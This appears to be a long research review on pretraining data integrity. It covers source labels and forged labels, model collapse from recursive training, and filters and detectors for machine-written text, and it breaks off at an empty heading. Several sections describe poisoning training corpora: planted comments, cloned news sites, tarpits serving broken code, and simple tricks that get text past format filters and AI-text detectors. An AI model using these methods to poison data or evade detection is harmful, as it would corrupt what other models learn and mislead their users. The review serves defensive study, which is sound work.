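MeCo's results include one test related to false beliefs, TruthfulQA, on which the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5% with labels. This is weak evidence that labels help, because two other models, one trained on more strictly selected text and one on 50% more text, both reached 37.8% without labels. Each score also has a margin of error of about three points, and the team trained each model only once.

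The MeCo model's score changed with the web address put before each question. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% with the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site; 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts; and 54.7% with no address. So the model associated different addresses with answers of different quality. But its knowledge was the same in all three cases, and a user who doesn't supply an address gets no benefit.

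### Forged labels

All these experiments used labels that correctly identified the document's origin, group or content. A forger would try to get false claims into the corpus under a good source's name. Suppose that a source's genuine documents are right about a yes-or-no question with probability r, and that a share φ of the documents with its label are forgeries that give the wrong answer. The reliability of the label is then

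r × (1 − φ).

If r is 95% and there are no forgeries, this label multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 19. The factor falls to 5.9 with 10% forgeries and to 2.0 with 30%. At about 47% it reaches 1, so the label no longer changes the odds.

Whether a label helps on a given question depends on the share of forgeries among the labelled documents about that question, which can be far from the average. If one document in 1,000 with a newspaper's label is forged, the label's overall reliability hardly changes. But if all the forgeries concern one missile strike, most of the labelled documents about that strike could be false. A model that had learned to trust the newspaper in general would absorb these forgeries more readily than unlabelled ones, much as wrong definitions with a usually reliable tag misled Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model.

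How easily someone can forge a label depends on who writes it. Anyone can type an outlet's name into the text of an article. The address that a web crawler records is harder to forge, since the operator of a cloned site can't normally make the crawler record the original's domain. The clone's address may look very similar, however, and models respond to the words in an address. In the MeCo experiments, models answered some questions better when given the address www.factquizmaster.com, a site that doesn't exist. Replacing each domain with a random string might be safer, because two nearly identical domains would get unrelated strings and the model would have to learn the clone's reliability separately. Random strings improved training efficiency as much as real addresses did, but the MeCo experiments didn't test them against forgeries.

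A crawler can also record a page's address correctly when the page's owner didn't write all of the text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes "third-party content injection", in which outsiders place text on web pages that they don't own. Signed records of origin could make some forgeries harder, but they wouldn't show whether the signer's claims are true.

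Even an honest label can mislead if it includes someone's rating of the source. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) examines how fact-checking models respond to altered reliability ratings. It argues that such ratings should not decide verdicts, partly because people can reasonably dispute the ratings.

### The missing experiment

To test whether source labels help keep a model from believing fabricated claims, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same mixture of true and fabricated claims and change only the labels. Each disputed question would have as many documents supporting the false answer as the true one, with similar length and style, so that the model couldn't identify the true answer by how often it appeared or how fluently it was written.

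The corpus would also need some questions that other evidence settles, so that the model could learn each source's record and apply it to the disputed questions. Without them, no model could tell which group of sources to believe, because the true and false sources would be symmetrical. Suppose one source has been right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and another on 10%, and they disagree. If they are independent, their records together favour the first source's answer by 81 to 1. A model trained without labels on only one document from each side would have no basis for preferring either answer, so even partial use of the labels should be easy to detect.

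In an experiment on source labels, each source should be right on some questions and wrong on others. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a dataset used to train fake-news detectors, recommends this mix because a detector can otherwise score well just by recognising the publisher. Similarly, if every document from one site were false, a model could do well by rejecting everything from that site, and the results wouldn't show how it handles a site that is mostly right.

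A test of source labels would need at least four versions of the corpus: one with no labels, one with accurate labels, one with random labels, and one in which some fabricated documents carry the label of a reliable source. The random labels would control for the benefit that even meaningless tokens can bring. In the fourth version, researchers could gradually increase the number of falsely labelled documents to find the point at which labels do more harm than good.

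The most important test would be to question the trained model with no source label in the prompt. If it gave more true answers only when the prompt named a reliable source, the labels would have made it easier to steer but would not have protected its beliefs. The researchers should also ask the model what each source claimed, to see whether it had kept the claims separate. Tian and Rizoiu found that a model's decisions can be inconsistent with its answers, so the tests should include tasks that depend on the disputed facts without asking about them.

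If the final unlabelled stage contains the same even mixture of true and false documents, it could teach the model to split its answers evenly again, whatever it had learned about the sources. Using only trusted documents in that stage might prevent this, but the control model trained without labels would need to finish on the same documents. Otherwise, the experiment would only measure the benefit of better data.

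Several 2026 studies cover parts of this design. *MAPLE* has competing answers and source labels, but none of its claims are false. Sutradhar and Roger include false claims without sources. The work on fact-checking models alters the labels, but those models judge claims they are shown. The existing models trained with labels are also small. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe them as proofs of concept that haven't had the fine-tuning of a modern chatbot, and expect more capable ones to get better at judging sources.

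## What happens when models train on the output of earlier models?

When a model's output goes online, later models can train on it, and its mistakes become part of their evidence. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy or variety that can follow when this happens repeatedly. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output hardly resembles the original data and often varies much less.

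Other researchers use the term "model collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, list at least four meanings, including error that grows without limit and output that shrinks to one or a few types. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, reports that at least eight definitions are in use. The same process can count as collapse under one definition but not another.

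### A bell curve that narrows

The simplest example needs no language model. Draw n numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1, and calculate their mean and variance. Then discard the numbers, draw n new ones from the bell curve with that mean and variance, and repeat. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write each round as

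new variance = old variance × χ² / (n − 1)

where χ² is the sum of the squares of n − 1 independent draws from a standard bell curve. Its average is n − 1, so the multiplier averages exactly 1, and one might expect the variance to stay where it is. But a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves only 99% of the starting value.

To find the typical loss, write the multiplier as 1 + x, where x has an average of zero and a variance of 2/(n − 1). For small x, log(1 + x) is about x − x²/2, which averages −1/(n − 1). When n is large, the logarithm of the variance after T rounds is therefore about −T/n, and the variance in a typical run is about

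exp(−T/n).

With 100 numbers per round, the typical variance falls to 37% of its starting value of 1 after 100 rounds and to less than 1% after 500. The average variance stays at 1 because a few runs end with a variance far above 1, while in most runs it shrinks towards zero.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that the distance between the fitted curve and the original, averaged over runs, grows without limit. Ott proves that in any single run the distance almost certainly settles at a finite value, because the mean stops moving once the variance is close to zero. Whether the models collapse therefore depends on the definition. If collapse means unlimited error, it occurs in the average but not in individual runs. If it means vanishing variance, it occurs in practically every run.

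With sampling error alone, the narrowing takes about n rounds, and a developer's n can be in the billions. When models deteriorate within a few rounds, something else is probably responsible. Shumailov and colleagues name two other sources of error. The model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two humps, or the training procedure may be biased. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that bias in the fitting method speeds up collapse.

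### Rare facts and accidental agreement

Rare facts can disappear much sooner. If an item has a probability of 0.001 and a model generates 1,000 samples, the chance that none contains the item is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the item is missing, a model that trains only on those samples and learns by counting gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, an item that appears once in the original 1,000 samples has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds of such training, and an item that appears ten times has about an 82% chance.

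Language models do more than count, and they can write sentences that were not in their training data. This protects claims that follow a pattern, such as multiplications, but not isolated facts such as birthdays. A model that has lost a birthday may still give a date when asked, and the date will probably be wrong.

Recursive training can also settle a disagreement at random. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 cake recipes give the wrong temperature of 450°F. A model learns these proportions and writes 100 new recipes, the next model learns from those, and so on. The share of wrong recipes might go from 70% to 74% and then to 69%, and it keeps changing at random until all the recipes agree, which takes about 120 rounds on average. Shumailov and colleagues note that the chance of ending on a particular outcome equals its share in the original data, so in 70% of runs all 100 recipes will end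 up giving 450°F. A reader who found those recipes would see unanimous support for a false claim, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone.

### A small model trained on its own output

Shumailov and colleagues tested language models using OPT-125m, a small model that Meta had pretrained. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. This produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next generation. They ran the whole experiment five times.

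They measured each generation's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss, on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after it was fine-tuned on real articles. Generations that trained only on synthetic text did worse, by an amount the paper gives as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a range of increases or a single rise of eight points. Performance deteriorated only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the real data.

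One prompt was about medieval church towers. The first generation described an 18th-century church "which dates from the late 19th century". Recursive training can't have caused this mistake, because that model had trained only on real text. The fifth generation wrote a list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Some of the decline probably came from generating text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so unusual wording tended to drop out in every round even before any sampling error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found, similarly, that error rose faster from one generation to the next when they lowered the temperature, which makes a model choose likely words more often. Shumailov and colleagues also tried penalising repeated phrases, in case repetition was causing the collapse, but perplexity doubled.

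### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing the original

Developers normally keep their old data when they train a new model, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested synthetic text both as a replacement for old data and as an addition to it. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even their "real" data was synthetic. After each round, the latest model wrote a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to everything collected so far.

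The models' loss on the original type of story rose from round to round with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. Because the accumulated datasets were larger, the team also tried replacing the data with larger and larger sets of purely synthetic stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that the original data matters, not just the amount of text.

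Linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, shows why. The first model learns from real examples. Each later model learns from answers that the previous model produced, with new random noise added. Let E be the first model's squared error. With replacement, every round adds another E, so the error after k rounds is kE. With accumulation, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore moves the fitted weights only 1/i as far, which multiplies its contribution to the squared error by 1/i². The total is

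E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²),

which never exceeds E × π²/6, or about 1.64E.

| Error as a multiple of E | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New synthetic data replaces the old | 10 | 100 | None |
| Synthetic data only, but more each round | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| Original data kept, synthetic data added | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

In this example, the synthetic data does a limited amount of harm, since a model trained on the first batch alone would have an error of E. Accumulation worked less well in one of the team's other experiments. When they trained image generators on pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly even with the original pictures in the training data.

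### When a small share of synthetic data sets a limit

In that regression, the noise in each synthetic batch is as likely to push the model one way as the other. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, assume instead that the synthetic data follows a slightly different rule from the real data. For a simple version of the problem, they find that

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, σ² the noise in the data, p the synthetic share, and c² the average squared gap between the answers that the two rules give. More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

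The paper warns that collapse can occur even if only 1% of the data is synthetic. "Collapse" here means that adding data stops reducing the error, which can happen when the error is already tiny. Suppose that σ² and c² are both 1 and d is 100. With 1% synthetic data, the second term is 0.0001, and the first term stays larger until there are a million examples. If the synthetic share is 24%, as Visokay and colleagues estimate for web pages, the second term is about 0.058 and becomes larger than the first after roughly 1,700 examples. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' accumulating regression models also meet this definition of collapse.

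The result depends on the synthetic share and the gap between the rules both staying above zero as the dataset grows. A developer who could identify the synthetic examples might give them less weight, but any fixed weight above zero leaves some error that more data can't remove. In this model, the best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows. If models improved enough for c² to approach zero, the remaining error would also disappear.

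Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on children's stories mixed with another GPT-2 model's imitations. Moderate amounts of imitation slowed the improvement from adding more text. The team expected the improvement to level off eventually but observed only the slowdown.

If every synthetic text repeats the same misconception, collecting more such texts won't average it away. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) find a similar limit in a procedure that first picks the most relevant variables and then fits a model to them. If the synthetic labels make an irrelevant variable look more important than a relevant one, a larger sample alone can't correct the ranking.

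### Giving the first generation more weight

Ordinary training treats every document alike, whichever generation it comes from. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, January 2026) examines the harm this does. In its simplest case, a learner estimates an average. The first batch of data is real. In each later batch, a share α comes from a source centred on the learner's previous estimate, and the rest is real. The learner can't distinguish the real examples from the synthetic ones.

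If the learner weights all examples equally, the variance of its estimate after t rounds falls roughly in proportion to 1/t when α is at most one half, as it would with real data. When α is above one half, the variance falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/t²⁽¹⁻ᵅ⁾. At α = 0.9 the exponent is only 0.2, so halving the variance takes about 32 times as many rounds. When all the later data is synthetic, the variance rises to π²/6 times that of the first batch, the same factor as in the regression.

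Amin and colleagues prove that when α is close to 1, the learner can do better by giving the first batch a weight of 1 and each later batch a weight of 1 − α. With α = 0.9, ten rounds of equal weighting leave the variance at about 1.12 times that of the first batch, so the learner would have done better to stop after one round. With the unequal weights, the variance falls to about 0.92 times that of the first batch.

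The learner needs only the arrival time of each batch and a rough estimate of how much of it is synthetic. This suggests giving more weight to web pages archived before chatbots existed, which doesn't require classifying individual pages. However, those pages don't cover recent events.

Equal weighting does more damage in classification, where each example has a right or wrong label. If a model mislabels a certain kind of example and supplies 60% of the labels in each new batch, 60% of the new labels for that kind of example are wrong, and the next model learns the mistake from the majority. Amin and colleagues prove that in some very simple problems the error stops falling once α passes one half, even though new real data keeps arriving. Other algorithms can still reach the right answer at any level of contamination, but the proof does not account for how much computation they would need.

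In all these examples a single line of models trains on its own output, while the web contains text from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, treat the models as a network, with an arrow wherever one learns from another. A supply of human text, or a model that no longer changes, counts as a stable source. In their analysis, collapse depends on whether a model learns, directly or indirectly, from one with no path back to a stable source. In one example, a model trains only on its own output and collapses. A second model also collapses, because it learns from the first as well as from a stable source. A third doesn't learn directly from a stable source but avoids collapse, because the only model it learns from relies entirely on stable sources. Knowing which model wrote a document is therefore not enough to judge the risk.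 As with Pelet's account of the Danube crossing, one would also need to know where that model got its information.

### Checking outputs before reuse

*Beyond Model Collapse*, a 2024 paper on selecting synthetic data, argues that checking a model's outputs and keeping only some of them can prevent collapse. The paper gives computer code as an example, since developers can discard programs that don't work.

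Suppose 60% of a model's claims are true, and a checker accepts 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Checking multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 90/30, or 3, so about 82% of the accepted claims are true. If the next model is as accurate as the text it trained on, a second round of checking raises the figure to 93%. All of this improvement comes from the checker's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

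The average can hide claims that the checker gets wrong. If the checker accepts a popular misconception as readily as the truth, checking won't remove the misconception, and after several rounds most of the remaining errors will be ones the checker can't detect. A model that checks its own output has this problem with every false claim it has already learned as true. Proof checkers and tests that run the code don't depend on what the model has learned. Checking a claim about a news event would require trusted records of what happened.

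Selection also can't bring back a fact that the model no longer produces, and a checker that favours familiar statements would remove other rare facts. Zhang and Chen cite work by Qiao and colleagues (2026) showing that biased selection can speed up collapse.

### When synthetic text helps in pretraining

Developers already train capable models on large amounts of synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a fully synthetic training recipe. The most systematic comparison is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), which trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text.

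One kind of synthetic text was web pages that a model had reworded, either in a clear encyclopedic style or as questions and answers. The other was new "textbooks" that a model wrote from keywords and outlines. Kang and colleagues judged each mixture by the trained model's loss on human-written text from a range of subjects.

| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Reworded pages only | No faster |
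| One-third reworded pages, two-thirds web | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, on large datasets |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

The best share of reworded text was around 30%. Pages reworded by a model with 8 billion parameters made better training text than pages reworded by one with 3 billion, but using one with 70 billion brought no further gain and sometimes made the results worse.

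Reworded pages probably work better because each one still draws its content from a human document, whereas a textbook that a model writes from a few keywords can contain only what the model already knew. The comparison may overstate the benefit of rewording, though, because the web pages came from Common Crawl without filtering. Some of the benefit may have come from fixing bad prose, so a developer who starts with cleaner pages might gain less.

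Kang and colleagues say the results from the textbook data fit the predictions of model collapse, but their one-third mixture eventually did better than web text alone. The experiment covered only one round of training on synthetic text, so it can't show whether the benefits would last if each model generated the next one's data. It also didn't test whether the models' factual answers were right, so it would have missed any errors that remained after the rewording.

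### Lost variety, lost accuracy and deliberate forgery

A corpus can lose variety without losing accuracy. If models kept rewriting true articles about the same thousand famous events, every claim could be correct while all other subjects disappeared. Invented citations can make a corpus more varied but less accurate, because they rarely repeat. Perplexity can't distinguish these problems, because it rises whenever a model gets worse at predicting human text. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to ask each generation of models the same factual questions, including some about obscure subjects.

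Forgery differs from model collapse because someone chooses the errors. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) distinguishes collapse, which comes from gradual drift, from data poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately adds harmful examples. The reassuring results on accumulation depend on errors being random and partly canceling out, but a propagandist's errors all push in the same direction.

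Amin and colleagues' averaging problem can show what difference this makes. Suppose that forgers shift the average of every new batch by a fixed amount b, and that the learner weights all data equally. The forgeries move the estimate, the model's output then carries the shift into the next batch, and the same thing happens again. Over many rounds the total approaches

b × (1 + α + α² + …) = b / (1 − α).

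If a quarter of each new batch comes from the model, the final error is about 1.3b. If nine-tenths does, the error is 10b, even though the forgers have added no more false text. If no new real data arrives at all, the error has no upper limit, even if the learner keeps every document from the first batch.

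## Can fabricated text be filtered out before training?

Developers discard much of the text they collect before any model trains on it. A typical pipeline blocks certain websites, applies simple rules about format, removes duplicates and scores the quality of the remaining pages. Developers can also add a detector for machine-written text, and some have a language model rewrite the pages they keep. The table shows how much each step can help answer the three questions about a text.

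| Step | What it examines | Who or what wrote it? | Is its stated origin genuine? | Are its claims true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site blocklist | Web address | No | Only for known fakes | Indirectly, from the site's record |
| Format rules | Punctuation, repetition, length | Only crude machine text | No | No |
| Duplicate removal | Overlap with other pages | No | No | No |
| Quality classifier | Resemblance to chosen examples | No | No | No |
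| Machine-text detector | Wording and predictability | Yes, with errors | No | No |
| Rewriting by a model | The whole text | No, and it makes every page synthetic | No | No |

### Blocklists, format rules and duplicates

A blocklist is the only one of these steps that uses a source's track record. *CRED-1* (2026) merges two older lists into an open list of 2,672 low-credibility domains. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses a much larger set of ratings, which combines six fact-checking databases and covers 11,520 news domains. That is still a tiny part of the web. The 900 or so most central domains in Visokay and colleagues' ranking make up 0.001% of the total, which implies about 90 million domains, or nearly 8,000 for every rated one.

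A blocklist can exclude a cloned news site only after someone has reported it, so it misses new clones. A domain's old record can also mislead. For example, He and Govindan found that CGS.org, which belonged to a nonprofit called the Center for Governmental Studies in 1997, later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

Format rules come next. The rules used to build Dolma, an open training corpus, drop lines that don't end in punctuation, then reject pages with heavy repetition, too few common English words or too many bullet points. These rules remove a lot of junk, but they are easy to satisfy. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Anti-AI in the Wild*, 2026) tested them on the output of "tarpits", programs that some website owners use to trap AI companies' crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages. The filters let through 16.4% of the tarpit text, but 91.9% once the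 researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph.

They also tested a service that feeds crawlers computer code with deliberate errors. Of the samples they examined, 66.5% contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. Yet a public filtering pipeline passed 93.6% of the service's code, close to the 95.0% it passed of real code, because it checks the format and not whether the code works. Common Crawl already held 564 documents from the sources they traced, and one tarpit page had reached FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset.

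Removing duplicates reduces how often a model trains on the same text, but it doesn't identify which copy is genuine. If a crawler captured both The New Voice of Ukraine's website and its clone, deduplication would keep one copy of each genuine article, possibly the clone's. It would also keep the article planted on the clone, because nothing else matches it.

Comparing text also won't reveal that one person owns many sites with different articles. The researchers He and Govindan found 18 machine-written sites that shared one advertising account and had more than 290,000 posts between them. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author. The shared account number in the pages' code shows that the sites aren't independent, but developers normally lose it when they extract the text.

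### Quality classifiers reward style

The open dataset FineWeb-Edu relies on a small program that predicts how a language model would rate each page's educational value, from 0 to 5. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this program and two similar ones by having a model reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. Average scores rose with all three programs, and 5 to 7% of the pages that had scored 2 or less now passed a cut-off of 3.

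Part of the problem comes from the language model that supplies the ratings. When students rated 100 pages by the same criteria, their scores were 0.77 points lower on average. (The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewording, so the gap is probably smaller for typical pages.)

Some classifiers may even favour synthetic text. According to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English and French models, the classifier for the DCLM corpus learned to distinguish ordinary web pages from synthetic instructions and from highly rated posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

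Quality filters improve models' scores on standard tests. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes this to the removal of bad text rather than to a close match between the remaining pages and the high-quality examples. The bad text that these filters remove doesn't include fluent forgeries.

### Two ways to detect machine-written text

A trained classifier learns from examples of text that its developers know to be human or machine-written. Pangram, a widely used commercial detector, works this way. The other main approach, perplexity comparison, needs no such examples. It relies on the fact that one language model's text tends to be predictable to another. Because predictability also depends on the subject, Binoculars, the detector that He and Govindan used, calculates a ratio:

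score = average loss on the actual tokens / average loss on the tokens a second model would predict

An unusual subject raises both numbers, so it affects the ratio less than it affects the loss alone. A low score suggests that a model wrote the text. The method sometimes flags famous human writing, because models have memorised it. A program by He and Govindan classified a site that hosts the Bible as machine-written.

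They reduced such errors by combining the scores of several pages from each site. With one page per site, the program missed about 15% of machine-written sites. With 15 pages, it missed about 1.5% and wrongly flagged 0.12% of human sites. But in September 2026 the website builder Wix changed its software, and the program detected none of the 67 sites that the team then made with the new version. In a follow-up test, Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 pages, half of them from the new Wix sites, but it cost more than 300 times as much as the program.

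Trained classifiers can also fail on new models. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on the results and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector typically caught 99.9% of rewrites by the version it was trained on. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions did well on most new ones, but caught 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of those from Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. The failures coincided with the largest changes in vocabulary between versions.

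A web corpus contains text from many models, so updating the detector for newer models isn't enough. Detectors trained on three recent OpenAI models caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors together, the detectors wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions kept false alarms under 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

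Detectors have done much better in some other recent tests. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that general-purpose models can now match Pangram when asked who wrote a text. One member of the team works at Pangram's developer. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero, another commercial detector. But *SnapJudge* (2026), which covers math-heavy scientific text, found that Pangram missed most passages from the two newest models it tested.

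| Test | Detector | Machine-written text missed | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues, documents from 24 public datasets | Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon | 3% | At most 1 in 9,687 |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos, 400 texts | Pangram and GPTZero | 0% | 0% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, rewritten abstracts | Pangram 3.3.2 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model | 1 in 5,000 |
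| *SnapJudge*, mathematical passages by GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Pangram 4 | At least 75% | Not tested on these passages |
| Visokay and colleagues, web pages from before 2022 | Pangram 4 | Not applicable | 2 in 20,100 |

The detectors had different tasks in these tests. Desai and colleagues' 97% detection rate is for texts that a model both planned and wrote, while Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts kept a human author's content. Desai and colleagues also found rewritten human text harder to detect, and the best models recognised the machine's wording in only about 80% of those cases. Allaham and Diakopoulos's perfect result covers 200 human texts, too few to rule out a 1% false-alarm rate.

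The best commercial detectors rarely flag human writing as machine-written, so most of the uncertainty is about how much machine-written text they miss. Cheaper detectors both miss machine-written text and flag human writing. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector to a 1% false-alarm rate on a benchmark, but the rate was 4.5% on English-only pages and 28.5% on pages in English and another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates were triggering them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, reversed 20 to 27% of one detector's correct decisions by changing only the line breaks in abstracts.

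Price would limit the use of the better detectors on pretraining data. Desai and colleagues paid $27 per 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol, while Pangram's list price was $376. At those prices, checking a Common Crawl snapshot with 2 billion pages of similar length would cost about $54 million with GPT-6.1 Sol or $750 million with Pangram.

### What filtering does to the share of false claims

Suppose that 250 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of human pages. It removes 225 machine-written pages and 7.5 human ones. Of the 767.5 pages left, 25 are machine-written, or about 3%. If p is the original machine-written share, s the share of machine-written pages that the detector catches and f the share of human pages it wrongly flags, then

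share left = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

The result depends heavily on s. If half the machine-written pages came from a new model and the detector caught only 20% of that half, about 13% of the remaining pages would be machine-written.

These figures don't show how many of the remaining pages contain false claims. Suppose 10% of human-written pages and 5% of machine-written pages contain one. Filtering then raises the share of pages with a false claim from 8.75% to 9.8%, making the corpus slightly less accurate. If the figures are instead 5% for human-written pages and 20% for machine-written ones, filtering lowers the share from 8.75% to 5.5%. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, and a forgery written by a person has a 99% chance of passing the filter. Dolezal and colleagues found no clear relationship between AI text and false statements on new websites, so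 it is uncertain which case is closer to reality.

In the first case, the filter also discards about 214 machine-written pages with no false claims to remove 11 that have one. Some of the accurate pages would repeat what the corpus already contains, but others might not. The sites that He and Govindan found to rely on machine-written text include many small businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, and a plumber's own website may be the only place that lists which towns the business serves. A filter would also remove articles that a person researched and a model polished. Desai and colleagues' models could often identify who came up with a text's ideas as well as who wrote its prose, which might let developers keep such articles. None of these detector studies trained a model on the filtered text, so they don't show how much the lost pages matter.

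### Planted comments and rewriting

A blocklist of unreliable sites doesn't stop outsiders from posting false text in the comment sections of respectable ones. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues simulated this on archived pages. They estimate that 0.13% of Common Crawl pages would carry planted comments into a training set, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent version of the open Dolma corpus. The estimate applies to only one pipeline. It also assumes an attempt on every page, so a real campaign would probably reach far fewer.

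The filters barely distinguished planted comments from ordinary ones. One page passed the filters with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers handle comments separately from a page's main text, or compare snapshots of the same page to find recent additions.

Having a model rewrite documents removed some planted material but left most of the false claims. Strings of random characters survived in about 1% of documents, while claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting can also destroy evidence of a document's origin, such as an anachronistic word or a copied mistake, because it changes the wording but keeps most of the claims. If developers reworded pages in an encyclopedic style before scoring them for quality, more weak pages would pass.

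### Judging a whole corpus

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a collection as a whole looks suspicious. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, calculate three numbers for a corpus: how varied its vocabulary is, how steeply the frequency of its phrases falls off from common to rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. They compare these with a sample of text from before chatbots became common, using

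score = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where f is the list of three numbers, μ is their average in the older sample, and Σ records how much they vary and how they vary together. With only one number, the score would be its distance from the average in standard deviations.

In 36 small test collections, the score rose with the share of synthetic text, but vocabulary alone tracked that share slightly better, probably because the synthetic text consisted of repetitive templates, which are much easier to spot than fluent articles. A simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text flagged 21% of the legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples. Setting the threshold on a separate sample of clean text lowered the rate to about 4%.

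Myakala and colleagues then tested whether removing the most suspicious parts of a corpus would help a model learn eight invented facts. The model recalled seven or eight of them from the unfiltered corpus, which left little room for improvement. When they removed three-quarters of the text, they deleted some of the documents that stated the facts, and the model recalled only five or six. The experiment was tiny, so it is weak evidence about real corpora. The method also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it, so it is unsuitable for finding forgeries.

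### Marking text when someone creates it

A watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds to text as a model generates it. In a design that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses the previous token to split the vocabulary pseudorandomly into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones slightly more likely to come next. Anyone who knows the rule can count the green tokens. If the two groups are the same size, 200 tokens of unwatermarked text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7. A text with 140 green tokens is 5.7 standard deviations above average, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million texts.

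Checking for a watermark can be more reliable than guessing from style, but only if the model's developer takes part. People who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out, and people who use a watermarked model can have another model reword the output. Short texts and passages with little choice of wording, such as quotations, can't hold much of a signal. Filtering by watermark can therefore miss machine-written text and remove text that is true.

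Signed content records can show who signed an article and whether it has changed since. The publisher creates a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone changes a word, the check fails. A clone of The New Voice of Ukraine couldn't carry the newsroom's valid signature on its planted article unless someone had stolen the newsroom's key. But most web pages have no such record, and copying an article as plain text removes it. A crawler would have to check the signature before cleaning the page, because cleaning changes the text. Unsigned articles from honest publishers would look the same as forgeries, and a propagandist can sign false articles under a real name.

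Dated archives can be used to filter text without authors' cooperation. A capture date before ChatGPT's release nearly always rules out a chatbot, although some older pages contain machine translation, spam or output from early models. Dates on the pages themselves are less reliable, and He and Govindan found some that were later than the day Common Crawl captured the page. Dates in the text can mislead detectors. When Claude Opus 5.5 argued from a date in a text that the text must be older than language models, its accuracy on machine-written versions of human texts fell from 80.3% to 35.4%.

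Text in an old archive can be trusted to be human-written but not to be true, and the archive is already four years out of date. As it ages, it covers less of what people ask about, and changes in vocabulary make it a poorer standard for judging new text. Some specialised fields and languages may never have had much older text to archive.

### Reputation and minor sources

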